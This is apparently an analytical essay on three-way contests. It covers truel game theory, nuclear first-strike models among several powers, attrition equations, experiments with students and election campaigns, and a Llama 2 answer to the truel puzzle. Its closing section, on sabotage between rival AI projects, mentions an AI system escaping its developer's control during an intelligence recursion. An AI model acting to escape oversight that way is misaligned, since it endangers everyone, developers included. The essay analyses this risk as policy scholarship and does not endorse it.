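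All of these results assume that one hit settles the contest. If instead three players with one bullet each shoot at one another and only a sole survivor wins, a successful first shot is fatal to the shooter, as in the truel among perfect shots, because the bystander can wait until time 1 and kill the shooter with certainty. Adding a third player therefore brings the first shot forward if one hit defeats everyone else, but can remove the reason to fire if a hit still leaves another armed rival.

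### When one rival improves faster

In the examples above, every player's accuracy reaches 1 in the end, so slower players catch up. This gives them a reason to wait, which is the opposite of prevention. In Kurisu's most unequal example, the three players' accuracies are √*t*, *t* and *t*². The slowest player never fires before time 0.93 and waits until the end 92% of the time.

Prevention makes more sense for a player who will never catch up. In a noisy duel where one player's accuracy stays at 0.3 while the other's rises to 1, the weaker player wins 30% of the time and loses 70% by firing first, a deficit of 40 percentage points. If the stronger player fires first with accuracy *p*, the weaker player loses with probability *p* and wins with probability 0.3(1 − *p*). If a draw counts as halfway between winning and losing, the deficit is then 1.3*p* − 0.3, which reaches 40 points when *p*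 is 0.54.

The weaker player should therefore fire before the rival's accuracy passes 0.54. If the weaker player's accuracy were still 0.3 at the critical moment but would later become perfect, they could wait until the rival's reached 0.70. A player who expects to stay weaker thus has reason to strike earlier, even though they will probably lose. They need not fire immediately, because a later shot is just as good if it comes before the rival's accuracy passes 0.54.

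This duel can end in lasting peace only if both players miss. *When to Confront* (Sandroni and Urgun, 2017) instead models two players who can stay at peace indefinitely if neither attacks. They see the odds of victory change each period, and either can start a fight that the other cannot avoid. The loser loses more than the winner gains, so both would be better off if they never fought. Even so, greater patience makes a weaker player attack sooner and a stronger player wait longer. Waiting could improve a player's own odds or its opponent's, and the second possibility is a greater danger for the weaker player.

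Peace cannot last in this model, because the odds vary so widely that one side eventually becomes almost certain of winning and attacks. Real rivals whose odds stay within narrower limits might never reach that point. The model's odds also change at random, whereas a steadily improving rival would shift them in one direction. The model supports the idea that weakness encourages early attacks, but it does not show when a side would strike a rival that is pulling ahead.

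When there are several slower players, each may prefer that another player fire first. In one of Ha's noisy races, the fastest player has accuracy *t* at time *t* and the other two have *t*². Ha proposes that all three should be ready to fire at time 0.477. A slower player then wins 22.8% of the time by firing first, 26.1% if the fastest player fires first, and 29.5% if the other slower player does. Ha acknowledges that a slower player would gain by waiting while the others stayed ready to fire, so the proposed strategies are not a Nash equilibrium. The players in this race do not attack the leader, but a preventive strike on the leader could create the same problem if the attacker used its only shot while the other slower rivals kept theirs.

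## Three or more nuclear powers: models of who gains by striking first

Unlike a player hit in a truel, a nuclear power that has suffered a devastating attack may still be able to launch a second strike with missiles at sea or in hardened silos. An attacker must therefore estimate how much of the target's force would survive. According to a history from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter reasoned in 1959 that forces able to survive an attack would guarantee retaliation.

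*Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements* (Canavan 2001), a Los Alamos National Laboratory report, gives a numerical model of the decision whether to strike first. Two equal sides each have 500 missiles that an attack could destroy and 250 that it could not. The survivable missiles carry two warheads each. An attacker aims some warheads at the other side's vulnerable missiles, each with a 0.8 chance of destroying its target, and the rest at about 1,000 "value targets" such as airfields and ports. If *n* warheads land on these, they destroy a share 1 − *e*^(−*n*/1000) of the total value.

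| Warheads on each vulnerable missile | Attacker's warheads | Aimed at missiles | Warheads in the second strike | Damage to attacker | Damage to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 760 | 53% | 50% |
| 5 | 3,000 | 1,200 | 550 | 42% | 83% |

With one warhead per missile, about half the vulnerable missiles survive and the attacker fares slightly worse. With five warheads per missile, each missile is a much better target because one accurate warhead can destroy five. The attacker destroys 98% of the vulnerable missiles, and nearly all the retaliation comes from the survivable ones. The second strike is smaller than in the one-warhead case, even though both sides have more weapons.

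### Striking for gain and striking out of fear

Whether a first strike benefits the attacker depends on what would happen otherwise. In *Multipolar nuclear stability* (1998), Bracken distinguishes the incentive to strike rather than remain at peace from the incentive to pre-empt rather than wait for the rival to attack. In Canavan's model, the two can differ widely.

Canavan gives each side a weight *L* for how much it cares about damaging its rival relative to avoiding damage to itself. Peace then has a cost, because the rival stays undamaged. His formulas reduce to a simple rule, that a side would rather strike than stay at peace if

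damage from retaliation < *L* × damage inflicted.

Canavan sets *L* at 0.6. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would suffer 53% damage for a gain worth 30%, so it does not strike. With five, it would suffer 42% damage for a gain worth 50%, so it strikes. Striking becomes worthwhile at about 3.5 warheads per missile.

A side has much more to gain from striking first when it expects an attack than when it expects peace. On Canavan's scale, where 1 is the worst outcome, a side in the five-warhead case scores 0.33 if it strikes first, 0.38 if there is peace and 0.74 if its rival strikes first. Striking first therefore improves its score by only 0.05 compared with peace, but by 0.41 compared with waiting for an attack. Even a side with no wish to harm anyone, for which *L* is zero, would halve its own damage by firing first at a rival about to attack.

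If every weapon on both sides could survive an attack, neither incentive would exist between equals, however many warheads they had. Retaliation would do as much damage as the first strike, so firing first would not reduce a side's own losses. Attacking in peacetime would make sense only for a side that cared more about hurting its rival than about its own safety.

A crisis need not lead to war even in the five-warhead case. Neither side knows who will get the first chance to fire. If the odds are even, each side's expected cost is about 0.54, well above the cost of peace, so both would rather stay out of the crisis. Canavan calculates that they will keep this preference as long as each side's chance of going first is between 12% and 88%.

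Smaller arsenals can weaken the restraint on striking first. When Canavan runs the model on successive stages of American and Russian arms reductions, the penalty for being struck first falls, so the fear of going second does less to discourage a strike. However, halving *L* for both sides removes nearly all the danger. Robert Powell, a theorist of deterrence, argued in 1990 that a state would submit rather than begin a general nuclear war, which would mean that no state ever strikes for gain. Canavan and Powell disagree about what states want, which cannot be determined by counting missiles. Canavan accepts Powell's argument for wars of extinction but not for limited attacks on military targets.

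### Every coalition at once

With three armed powers, one can attack another in six ways, and a war between one power and the other two together can begin in six more. With five, there are 30 possible first strikes if every power joins one of two camps, and 180 if some can stay out.

Martin Shubik, who had brought the truel into political theory, helped to model wars among three or more nuclear powers. In Bracken and Shubik's *Worldwide Nuclear Coalition Games* (1993), one coalition strikes first and another retaliates with its surviving weapons to leave the attackers as badly off as possible. The coalitions also include states without nuclear weapons, as potential targets.

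Best and Bracken (1995), in *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World*, measure how strongly the major nuclear powers are inclined to refrain from a pre-emptive attack in every possible coalition. For each country, they count its offensive weapons, how many of them are vulnerable, its defensive weapons and the national assets an attacker could destroy. The usual index for two sides divides each side's cost of striking first by its cost of striking second, then multiplies the two ratios. A low result means strong pressure to strike first, and Canavan's five-warhead example gives about 0.2. Because one pair of ratios cannot cover several powers, Best and Bracken combine the incentives over all the coalitions.

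Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide missile defences generally make a first strike more tempting when there are two superpowers. A defence that a full attack would overwhelm may still cope with the few missiles left after a surprise attack, so it is most useful to the side that fires first. NDU Press's *Strategic Assessment 2025* describes a related belief from the first nuclear era, that defences push rivals to build more offensive weapons to be sure of a second strike.

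Best and Bracken found that in a world of several nuclear powers, small to medium-sized American and Russian defences reduce the overall inclination to pre-empt. The defences make the United States and Russia more inclined to pre-empt, but they reduce the other countries' inclination by more.

Suppose a large power's missile defences can stop 200 incoming warheads. A small rival with 300 can land only 100 in a first strike, so it has less reason to attack, while a large rival with 3,000 can land 2,800. But if the large power strikes first and destroys half the small rival's weapons, its defences can stop the remaining 150, so the large power has more reason to attack.

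Best and Bracken's conclusion depends on adding together incentives that perhaps should not be combined. One attacker is enough to start a war, and Canavan argues that three powers are only as stable as their least stable pair. By that test, American and Russian defences could make war more likely even as Best and Bracken's overall measure improved. Their result also comes from a period when the two largest arsenals were shrinking and China's was small. A defence that could weaken an attack by a few hundred warheads would do much less against an arsenal several times larger.

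### A strong side and a weak side

Canavan's three-power model has two strong sides with about 5,000 weapons each and a third whose arsenal grows from 300 towards theirs. One strong side faces both of the others, which do not fight each other. This resembles the United States facing Russia and China, though Canavan avoids naming countries because nobody knows their real aims.

The third power barely changes the relationship between the two strong ones; the danger is between a strong side and the weak one. When the weak side has 300 weapons, the strong side can land about 2,200 on the weak side's value targets and expect fewer than 100 in return. For the strong side, striking first scores about 0.1 and peace scores 0.38, where lower is better. Its motive is prevention, because the same attack would score about 0.5 once the weak side had caught up. Canavan repeats the phrase "killing the viper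 in its nest" for this. The incentive appears when the weak side has roughly 1,400 weapons or fewer.

The weak side has nothing to gain from a war, but may strike first because it expects an attack. Canavan says this avoids a far greater cost, but the difference is small in his own equations. With 300 weapons, the weak side's cost is about 0.87 if it strikes first and 0.90 if it waits, because the strong side can ruin it either way. A government in this position would probably do better to hide its missiles or negotiate.

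The strong side's incentive is suspect too. If the weak side struck first with all 300 weapons, it would destroy about a quarter of the strong side's value targets. After retaliating, the strong side would have a cost of about 0.2, still below the cost of peace, so in the model it would accept a nuclear attack to destroy a minor rival. Canavan infers from the absence of such wars that real states care less about damaging their rivals than he assumed. The incentive disappears if the strong side gives harm to its rival no more than about a tenth of the weight it gives harm to itself.

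He also leaves out what the other strong side might do while its main rival uses nearly half its weapons on another target. In a truel among good shots, the main reason not to fire is what the third player might do next.

### Three forces wearing one another down

Exchange models describe a war of two blows. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, described a long battle in 1916 with equations in which each side's losses depend on the current size of the other side. Kress, Caulkins and colleagues (2017), in *Lanchester Model for Three-Way Combat*, extend them to three forces, which they number 0, 1 and 2. The size of force 0 changes at the rate

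d*I*₀/d*t* = −*a*₀₁*y*₀₁*I*₁ − *a*₀₂*y*₀₂*I*₂.

Here *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the sizes of the other two forces, *a*₀₁ is the rate at which each unit of force 1 destroys force 0 when firing at it, and *y*₀₁ is the share of force 1's fire that goes to force 0. The other forces have matching equations. The shares stay fixed until one force is gone, and the two survivors then direct all their fire at each other. Under Lanchester's square law, the winner is the side whose effectiveness multiplied by the square of its size is larger.

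The paper gives no simple rule for when the weakest force wins, but individual cases can be calculated. If three equally effective forces of 40, 35 and 25 each split their fire evenly between the other two, the gaps between them widen and the 40 wins. If the 40 and the 35 instead fire only at each other while the 25 fires at the 40, the 40 is destroyed first, leaving about 20 of the 35. The 25, which has taken no losses, then defeats the remaining 20 and has about 15 left.

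The weakest force doesn't always benefit from being larger, though. With the same targets, a third force of 12 would lose to what remained of the force of 35, but a third force of 7 would win. The smaller force does less damage to the force of 40, which therefore does more damage to the force of 35 before being destroyed. These wins are narrow and depend on the two larger forces ignoring the third until one of them is destroyed.

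Kress, Caulkins and colleagues also find cases in which the third force cannot win but can choose the winner. When the other two aim 90% of their fire at each other, the third can make either of them win by changing how it divides its own fire between them.

*The Attrition Dynamics of Multilateral War* (Kress, Lin and MacKay, 2018) models a war in which every side can change its targets as the fighting continues. Each side wants as many survivors of its own and as few enemy survivors as possible. In this model, either one side is strong enough to beat all the others combined, or the war continues until everyone is destroyed. If the forces are equally effective, the winner must be larger than the rest put together. Forces of 40, 35 and 25 would therefore destroy one another, because whenever one gets close to dominance, the others turn their fire on it.

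The weakest side regains its advantage if each side aims only to reduce its own losses. The two strongest then tend to fight each other, as in most truels.

Neither attrition model includes the option of staying at peace, so neither can show whether a war would start. Kress, Lin and MacKay's scoring would also be a poor guide to deciding whether to go to war. Each side's score is its own survivors minus everyone else's, so all three forces would score higher if everyone were destroyed (0 each) than if they stayed at peace (−20, −30 and −50).

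To become dominant through a surprise attack, the force of 40 would have to destroy more than 20 of its rivals' 60 units before they could respond. A less successful attack would leave it in the same stalemate, with everyone still shooting.

### The United States, Russia and China

China's arsenal has made this a practical question. According to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates reported by Asia Times, China had up to 600 warheads in January 2025, compared with 500 a year earlier, and was building about 350 new missile silos.

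The Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Age* argues that three great nuclear powers will have stronger reasons to use nuclear weapons in a crisis than two did. Litwak's *Tripolar Instability* also says the balance of terror is becoming less stable as arms control breaks down and new technologies arrive. Cioffi-Revilla's *Deterrence Among Three to Twelve Nuclear Powers* goes furthest, arguing that no level of armament can make deterrence stable among three or more adversaries unless they form two alliances.

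Hvylya's *No nuclear deal can satisfy U.S., Russia and China at once* reports an analysis by Amy Nelson and Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution. They point out that Washington will not let Russia and China each match the size of its arsenal, while Russia and China will not accept a combined total below the American one. These incompatible demands are an obstacle to a treaty, but they don't by themselves give any of the three a reason to strike first.

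Nuclear powers can hold fire without a stable alliance or any agreement if each fears retaliation. Research described in Air University's *Asymmetric Core* nevertheless claims that regional nuclear powers leave the core empty, meaning that no coalition is stable, and make global stability "mathematically impossible".

The argument that the number of powers matters little depends on the fear of retaliation, and Canavan's five-warhead example can be used to test it. About 550 of the target's warheads survive a strike by one attacker. About 500 survive a joint strike by two attackers of the same size, because nearly all the retaliation comes from missiles that neither can destroy. A second attacker therefore hardly weakens a survivable force, but the target has to divide its retaliation between the two, so each suffers 22% damage instead of 42%.

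Larger survivable forces can deter two powers from jointly attacking a third. Suppose three equal powers have only survivable weapons, and the victim of a joint attack would split its retaliation evenly between the two attackers. Each attacker counts all the damage to the victim as a gain, at Canavan's weight of 0.6. By his equations, the attack stops being worthwhile once each power has about 1,750 warheads. If the weight is 0.3, about 260 are enough. An attack by one power alone is never worthwhile. These figures are illustrative, not recommended force sizes, but they provide a counterexample to the claim that no level of armament can deter a joint attack.

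Real nuclear forces are partly vulnerable to a first strike. Canavan assumes that one side keeps 40% of its submarines at sea and the other only 10%, and submarines in port are easy targets. Silos are vulnerable too, so building more of them may give an attacker more targets as well as giving the country more weapons. Most warnings about a third large arsenal start from total warheads, which don't reflect this vulnerability.

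American targeting policy also affects how much the third arsenal matters. The Atlantic Council published an argument that aiming only at enemy weapons increases the number of warheads the United States needs, while threatening cities in the most extreme circumstances might avoid a costly arms race. If the United States aims to destroy two rivals' missiles, it needs more warheads for every new Chinese silo, and those warheads look like preparation for a first strike. The number needed grows much more slowly if the aim is only to guarantee unbearable retaliation. That policy openly threatens civilians, though according to the same argument a massive strike on military targets would kill millions of them anyway.

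Survivable forces do less to determine what a third power would do once the other two were at war. Roberts (2000), in *Nuclear Multipolarity and Stability*, called crises among three or more nuclear states "largely uncharted territory" and warned that a third party might see irresistible benefits in joining late. By then, the first two would have used many of their weapons, while the third would still have all of its own. A power considering a first strike would therefore have to keep enough survivable weapons in reserve to deter the third power, which would leave fewer for disarming its target.

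## Whom people and language models attack in three-way contests

In most of the truels described so far, players who shoot aim at their strongest rival, and in some the weakest player does best by not shooting. Experiments and election campaigns provide good evidence that people attack the strongest rival, but much less evidence that weak players hold fire.

### Truels played by students

Cole (1970), in *Uelative Conflict*, hired 24 male students at Michigan State University to play truels in eight fixed groups of three. ("Uelative", from "n-uel", is his word for conflicts that at most one participant can win.) Each player began with 20 points and was eliminated after losing them all, and only a sole survivor won. On every move, the players simultaneously chose whom to attack. Each player's attacks always hit and removed a fixed number of points, so players differed in strength by damage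 rather than accuracy.

Each group played 78 of these games at each of six levels of inequality. In the following table, "9/6/3" means that the strongest player, A, removed nine points per attack, B removed six and C removed three. All figures are percentages.

| Damage by A/B/C | A opens on B | B opens on A | C opens on A | A wins | B wins | C wins | Nobody wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
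| 6/6/6 | 55 | 46 | 48 | 22 | 21 | 23 | 34 |
| 7/6/5 | 83 | 78 | 76 | 15 | 19 | 23 | 43 |
| 8/6/4 | 86 | 88 | 81 | 17 | 19 | 26 | 37 |
| 9/6/3 | 89 | 93 | 90 | 13 | 7 | 11 | 69 |
| 10/6/2 | 96 | 98 | 97 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 84 |
| 11/6/1 | 97 | 85 | 79 | 95 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Even a small difference in strength drew attacks to the stronger rival. At 7/6/5, about four in five opening attacks went to the stronger of the two available rivals, and at 10/6/2 nearly all did. At 11/6/1, where A was sure to win if it tried to, B and C attacked each other more often. Cole thinks they wanted to end a hopeless game quickly.

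He was testing a model he had developed with James Phillips and Alan Hartman. At the start of a game, the threat from each rival is proportional to the square of the damage it can do, and a player attacks each rival in proportion to its threat. Players then reason that a rival they are likely to attack is also likely to attack them, which makes it more threatening. Each round of this reasoning squares the ratio between the threats. At 7/6/5, B faces threats in the ratio 49 to 25, so the model predicts that B will attack A 66% of the time without this reasoning and 79% after one round of it. Students playing B attacked A 78% of the time.

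The correlations between predicted and actual opening attacks were at least 0.99 when B's and C's choices at 11/6/1 were excluded. Cole still rejected the model because A's and C's choices differed significantly from its predictions. He had also estimated the amount of reflection from the students' own choices, which makes the close fit less impressive.

The weakest player won most often at 7/6/5 and 8/6/4, as truel theory would suggest for rivals of similar strength. With larger gaps the strongest player did better than the weakest, but usually nobody won. At 10/6/2, nobody wins if B and C both attack A while A attacks B. A eliminates B in two moves and has four points left. A needs two more moves to eliminate C, and C removes A's last four points in the same two moves.

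The result at 9/6/3 is harder to explain. The model gave C a 67% chance of winning, but C won only 11% of the time. If everyone had kept attacking the rival who did the most damage, A and B would have eliminated each other on the third move, and C would have won with all 20 points. After the opening move, however, the students chose the more damaging rival less consistently, perhaps because C, whom nobody had yet hit, now had the most points. A weak player may therefore avoid attack at first but become a target once the stronger players have damaged each other.

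In Hartman's *Development and Test of a Model of Conflict in a Truel* (1970), every attack removed one point, and stronger players differed only in having more points to lose. The two weaker players still followed the usual rule of attacking the strongest opponent quite consistently. The strongest player's choice was less predictable and depended on how the points were distributed.

### When people hold fire

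Cole's groups also played 180 games each in which they could pass instead of attacking. If all the survivors passed three times in a row, the game ended and they divided 100 points in proportion to the points they had left. Inequality made the students pass less often. They passed on 17% of their opportunities when all three were equally strong, about 10% at 7/6/5 and 1.4% at 10/6/2. Except at 11/6/1, the strongest, middle and weakest players did not differ significantly in how often they passed.

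The way the students were paid probably explains much of this. In each group, whoever scored the most points over six hours received double the usual wage of $1.50 an hour. Three players who shared the points equally were no closer to the bonus than if they had all been eliminated. Players therefore gained very little from peace, much as in truels that give a standoff the same payoff as death. The bonus also gave a player who could not win a reason to stop the others from winning, which Cole suggests may explain some of the games without a survivor.

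The stakes were small too. Each nine-dollar bonus depended on about 120 games, so a game was worth less than eight cents on average. People who risked elimination in these games might be far more careful if their lives were at stake. Playing hundreds of games with the same opponents could have encouraged cooperation or revenge, but Cole randomly reassigned the players' labels before each game, which made it hard to know whom to reward or punish.

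These games are also a poor test of the advice that the weakest player should hold fire. That advice applies mainly when players shoot in turn, but Cole's players moved simultaneously. The games with passing also had a known limit of seven moves.

The ability to retaliate seems to have made players more restrained. Cole describes a 1967 experiment by Willis and Long in which three equal players could each eliminate a rival with one attack, but a player who was hit could still strike back. Once all three had passed twice in a row, they almost always kept passing until the game ended, but nearly everyone was eliminated if anyone attacked. The position of nuclear powers that can launch a second strike is closer to this game than to a truel in which eliminated players cannot shoot.

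In another set of games, Cole let players form enforceable alliances before the first move. Two groups could make non-aggression pacts, which prevented allies from ever attacking each other. Two other groups could make defence pacts, which let allies attack each other once the third player was gone. In the three games from 7/6/5 to 9/6/3, players formed a non-aggression pact at the first opportunity 90% of the time, but a defence pact only 22% of the time.

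The possibility of betrayal also changed whom they wanted as an ally. They made 57% of first offers to the stronger rival under non-aggression pacts, but 68% to the weaker rival under defence pacts, since the weaker could do less harm if the alliance broke down. Only six students played under each kind of pact, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the difference is consistent with the theory that players can keep an agreement to hold fire more easily if somebody enforces it.

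### Attacks in election campaigns

Politicians also have to decide whether to attack a rival and which one, and they have more at stake than a student's bonus. In Skaperdas and Grofman's 1995 model, no candidate in a three-way race attacks the weaker of their two opponents, and a candidate who is far behind attacks nobody. According to *Going Negative in Comparative Perspective*, Theilmann and Wilhite tested the model in 1998 by asking political consultants what they would do in hypothetical races. As the model predicted, the consultants chose to attack when behind and to campaign positively when ahead.

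Consultants lose nothing if they answer wrongly about a hypothetical race, but *Electoral Campaign Attacks* (Nakaguma and Souza, 2022) studies real attacks, using data from more than 10,000 Brazilian mayoral races in 2012 and 2016. Brazilian law gives candidates a right of reply to slander and false accusations, and the resulting lawsuits identify both the attacker and the target.

In single-round races where three candidates each won at least 15% of the vote, the second-placed candidate attacked the leader 5.2% of the time, the leader attacked the second-placed candidate 4.5% of the time, and the third-placed candidate attacked the leader 3.1% of the time. All three were more likely to attack the higher-placed of their two rivals. The third-placed candidate attacked the leader less often than the second-placed candidate did, which is some evidence that the weakest candidate holds back.

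Lawsuits are an imperfect measure of attacks because a leading candidate may be more willing to sue. The rankings also come from the final result, which the attacks may have changed. To test whether a candidate's standing itself attracts attacks, Nakaguma and Souza compared candidates who had narrowly finished second with others who had narrowly missed second and finished third. At the next election, rivals attacked the former runners-up at more than double the rate for those who had come third, a difference of about two percentage points. Part of this gap arises because runners-up are more likely to stand again. Among those who do stand again, a cautious estimate of the effect is 3.7 points, but the standard error is 2.3, so the true effect could be zero.

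Nakaguma and Souza also found that the two leading candidates attacked each other less when the third was stronger. When the third candidate's vote share was ten percentage points higher, the second was 2.3 percentage points less likely to attack the first. In their model, an attack drives away some of the target's supporters, who divide equally between the attacker and the bystander. Giving votes to the bystander is more dangerous for the attacker when the bystander is stronger. Nakaguma and Souza cite a field experiment by Galasso and colleagues in which a negative advertisement increased support for the candidate who was neither attacker nor target.

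In two-candidate races, each candidate attacked the other 5.4% of the time. With three candidates, the rate was 2.8% per possible target, but each candidate had two, so the average number of rivals attacked per candidate was almost the same. The lower rate per target therefore does not mean that three-way races are more peaceful overall. Places with three candidates may also differ from places with two in other ways that affect campaigning.

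The voting system changes who attacks whom. Brazilian municipalities with more than 200,000 registered voters hold a runoff between the top two candidates if nobody wins outright. Nakaguma and Souza found that third-placed candidates became significantly more aggressive under this system, and that attacks between the second and third candidates became much more frequent. A candidate who needs only second place has good reason to attack the rival holding it, even if another rival is stronger. The weakest candidate's relative restraint in single-round races therefore seems to depend on what that candidate can gain by attacking, and contestants may choose different targets when two can survive than when only one can.

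Nakaguma and Souza cite several laboratory experiments and studies of sport in which contestants were more likely to sabotage abler rivals. But most people who lose a match or an election can compete again, unlike those eliminated by an armed rival. Most candidates in the Brazilian data also attacked nobody. These studies are better evidence about whom people attack than about whether they would start a fight that could kill them.

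### A language model's answer to the truel puzzle

Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, also chose the strongest target. *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond* (2024) gave the truel puzzle to Llama 2, GPT-4 and Gemini as a test of logical reasoning, and rated GPT-4 the best of the three. Llama 2, playing Gunner A, chose to shoot Gunner C, who never misses. Its answer compared C with the less accurate Gunner B as targets, but left out the option of holding fire.

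If A shoots at C and hits, B has nobody left to shoot except A, which is why the weakest player in Shipman's truel does better by holding fire. Llama 2's explanation got this difficult part of the puzzle wrong. According to that explanation, shooting C would make B less likely to shoot A, because B would then have to shoot at C.

One answer from an old model is very weak evidence about how language models behave in conflicts. Llama 2 had nothing at stake and faced no opponents who could respond, so its answer cannot be used to estimate how often a model would strike first in a crisis. Even a correct answer might only mean that the solution was in a model's training data, since the puzzle has been in print for decades. A better test would also pose the puzzle under different rules, such as drawing lots to decide who fires each shot, which would make Llama 2's choice correct. A model that gave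 the same answer under both sets of rules, whether to attack the strongest or to hold fire, would probably be answering out of habit.

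## Sabotage between rival AI projects when there are more than two

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, describes a threat they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. States would carry it out while a rival was still building something dangerous, whereas a second strike comes after an attack.

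Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly every cognitive task. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with sole access to ASI could develop weapons faster than anyone else and might even find a way round its rivals' nuclear forces. Other states could not rely on its promises, so they would rather sabotage the project than wait to see how its owner behaved. Such sabotage is prevention, because the saboteur fears what the project will become, although Hendrycks and Khoja call it pre-emption.

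The clearest trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months could then become an unbeatable advantage. The developer could also lose control of the resulting AI, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies.

A saboteur might start with cyberattacks on data centres and move to missile strikes if those failed. Hendrycks and Khoja think today's AI projects are easy targets because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories also have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

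In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney reconstruct the argument that the threat of sabotage should deter the leader in AI. In their version, the United States is the leader and China is the possible saboteur. China would rather risk war than live under American domination, and the United States would rather slow down than fight China. If both governments understand this, the United States holds back, probably by negotiating a joint slowdown, and China has no need to attack.

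In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American ASI to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show how quickly the odds fall when an argument depends on every step being true.

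### The main objections and the replies

A state deciding whether to sabotage its rivals' AI projects has to know how far they have got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. Its example is the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American policymakers in January 2025 because it had needed far less infrastructure than American models. If a state misses a breakthrough, it may end up under its rival's control. It may also see a breakthrough where there is none and bomb an ordinary cloud-computing project, and the fear of such mistakes could set off the spiral that Schelling described.

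The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* points out that the Soviet Union's covert nuclear test was easier to detect than a new algorithm, because the test left radioactive material that British and American aircraft could sample, while an algorithm leaves no such trace.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes war more likely, but say this is true of any race to ASI, with or without MAIM. They want inspections and other forms of transparency, and expect states to accept these only if a threat of sabotage gives them a reason to. The first point seems right. But under the second, states would have to open their data centres to rivals who have threatened to attack them, and an inspection that reassures a rival could also reveal where to attack.

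Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that anyone could say when a project had gone too far, because a developer can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line, and that vague lines can deter too. For example, American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be. A small act of sabotage can also serve as a warning.

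A recursion could begin without any obvious first day, though, whereas everyone would notice a national blackout. Delaney calls even this red line "fuzzy and continuous". Another critic, David Abecassis, fears a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say it would take months to years in most projections.

The hardest objection to answer is that sabotage may not cost the target enough. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state which gives in to the threat loses its project anyway. Suppose ASI is worth *V* to the state that builds it, the attempt costs *C*, and sabotage stops it with probability *p*. The attempt is worth making if

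(1 − *p*)*V* > *C*.

If sabotage works nine times in ten, a state should still pursue its AI project as long as the prize is worth more than ten times the cost. A government that expects a successful project to let it dominate the world would probably think it was. Wildeford and Delaney add that sabotage may only cause a delay, because the target can rebuild its data centres or train its models elsewhere.

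Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race, because that state must spend money and time protecting its project, which raises *C* and slows it down. If the state refuses to negotiate and fortifies its data centres instead, its rivals will know what it intends and can justify "sober next steps". But if those steps are the real deterrent, MAIM depends on the risk of a wider war.

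Wildeford and Delaney think this risk might deter the saboteur instead. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide American dominance was less dangerous than nuclear war, and American leaders might dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can begin with mild sabotage and agree in advance on how they would escalate. They also regard the bid for dominance as the real aggression and expect rivals to attack it whether or not anyone has adopted MAIM.

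That last claim matters most to their case. Agreed rules should make attacks less dangerous if states would attack each other's projects anyway, but if they wouldn't, a doctrine that treats data centres as legitimate targets could make attacks more likely. Delaney notes that kinetic attacks on a rival's civilian AI projects are still far outside normal state behaviour, although he accepts that norms can change quickly.

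### Why the reasons for racing are also reasons not to

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes sabotage as one of the costs of racing to build ASI. People who want the United States to race assume that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that a race would be extremely dangerous.

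If ASI is decisive, a rival has good reason to attack before it is finished. A system that can defeat any army is also a deadly threat to its own developer if it escapes control. Losing control is more likely in a race, because an advantage is decisive only if capabilities improve too fast for other states to keep up, and that speed leaves little time to work out how to control the system. Even if the developer keeps control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, which would threaten the democracy the race was supposed to protect.

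Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Let *R* be the value of both holding back, *T* the value of racing alone, *P* the value of both racing and *S* the value of holding back while the other races. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q* should do the same if

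*q* > (*P* − *S*) / [(*P* − *S*) + (*R* − *T*)].

The more dangerous it is to race alone, the lower *T* is and the less trust a state needs. Katzke and Futerman infer that even far from perfect inspections could support a treaty, particularly because an ASI project would need data centres that are hard to hide. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) also finds conditions under which a moratorium on ASI would be in a state's own interest.

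The argument is weaker if states disagree about the danger. A government that thinks it can control ASI will highly value racing while others hold back. If it values that more than mutual restraint, *T* is greater than *R* and the trust dilemma becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Both versions also get harder with more states. Suppose two states each need to be at least 50% sure that the other will hold back. With a third state, each has two rivals, and either one can ruin the agreement by cheating. If the rivals decide independently, a state now has to be 71% sure of each, or 87% sure of each if it has five rivals.

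Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own ASI and a 20% chance that China will build ASI if the United States doesn't. A government concerned only with national survival would build it. If a second rival independently had a 20% chance of building ASI, the chance that at least one rival would build it would rise to 36%, and the case for building it first would look even stronger.

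### What a third capable actor changes

Most of the debate about MAIM is about two countries. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) finds that research on AI and global power similarly concentrates on the superpowers and often overlooks everyone else.

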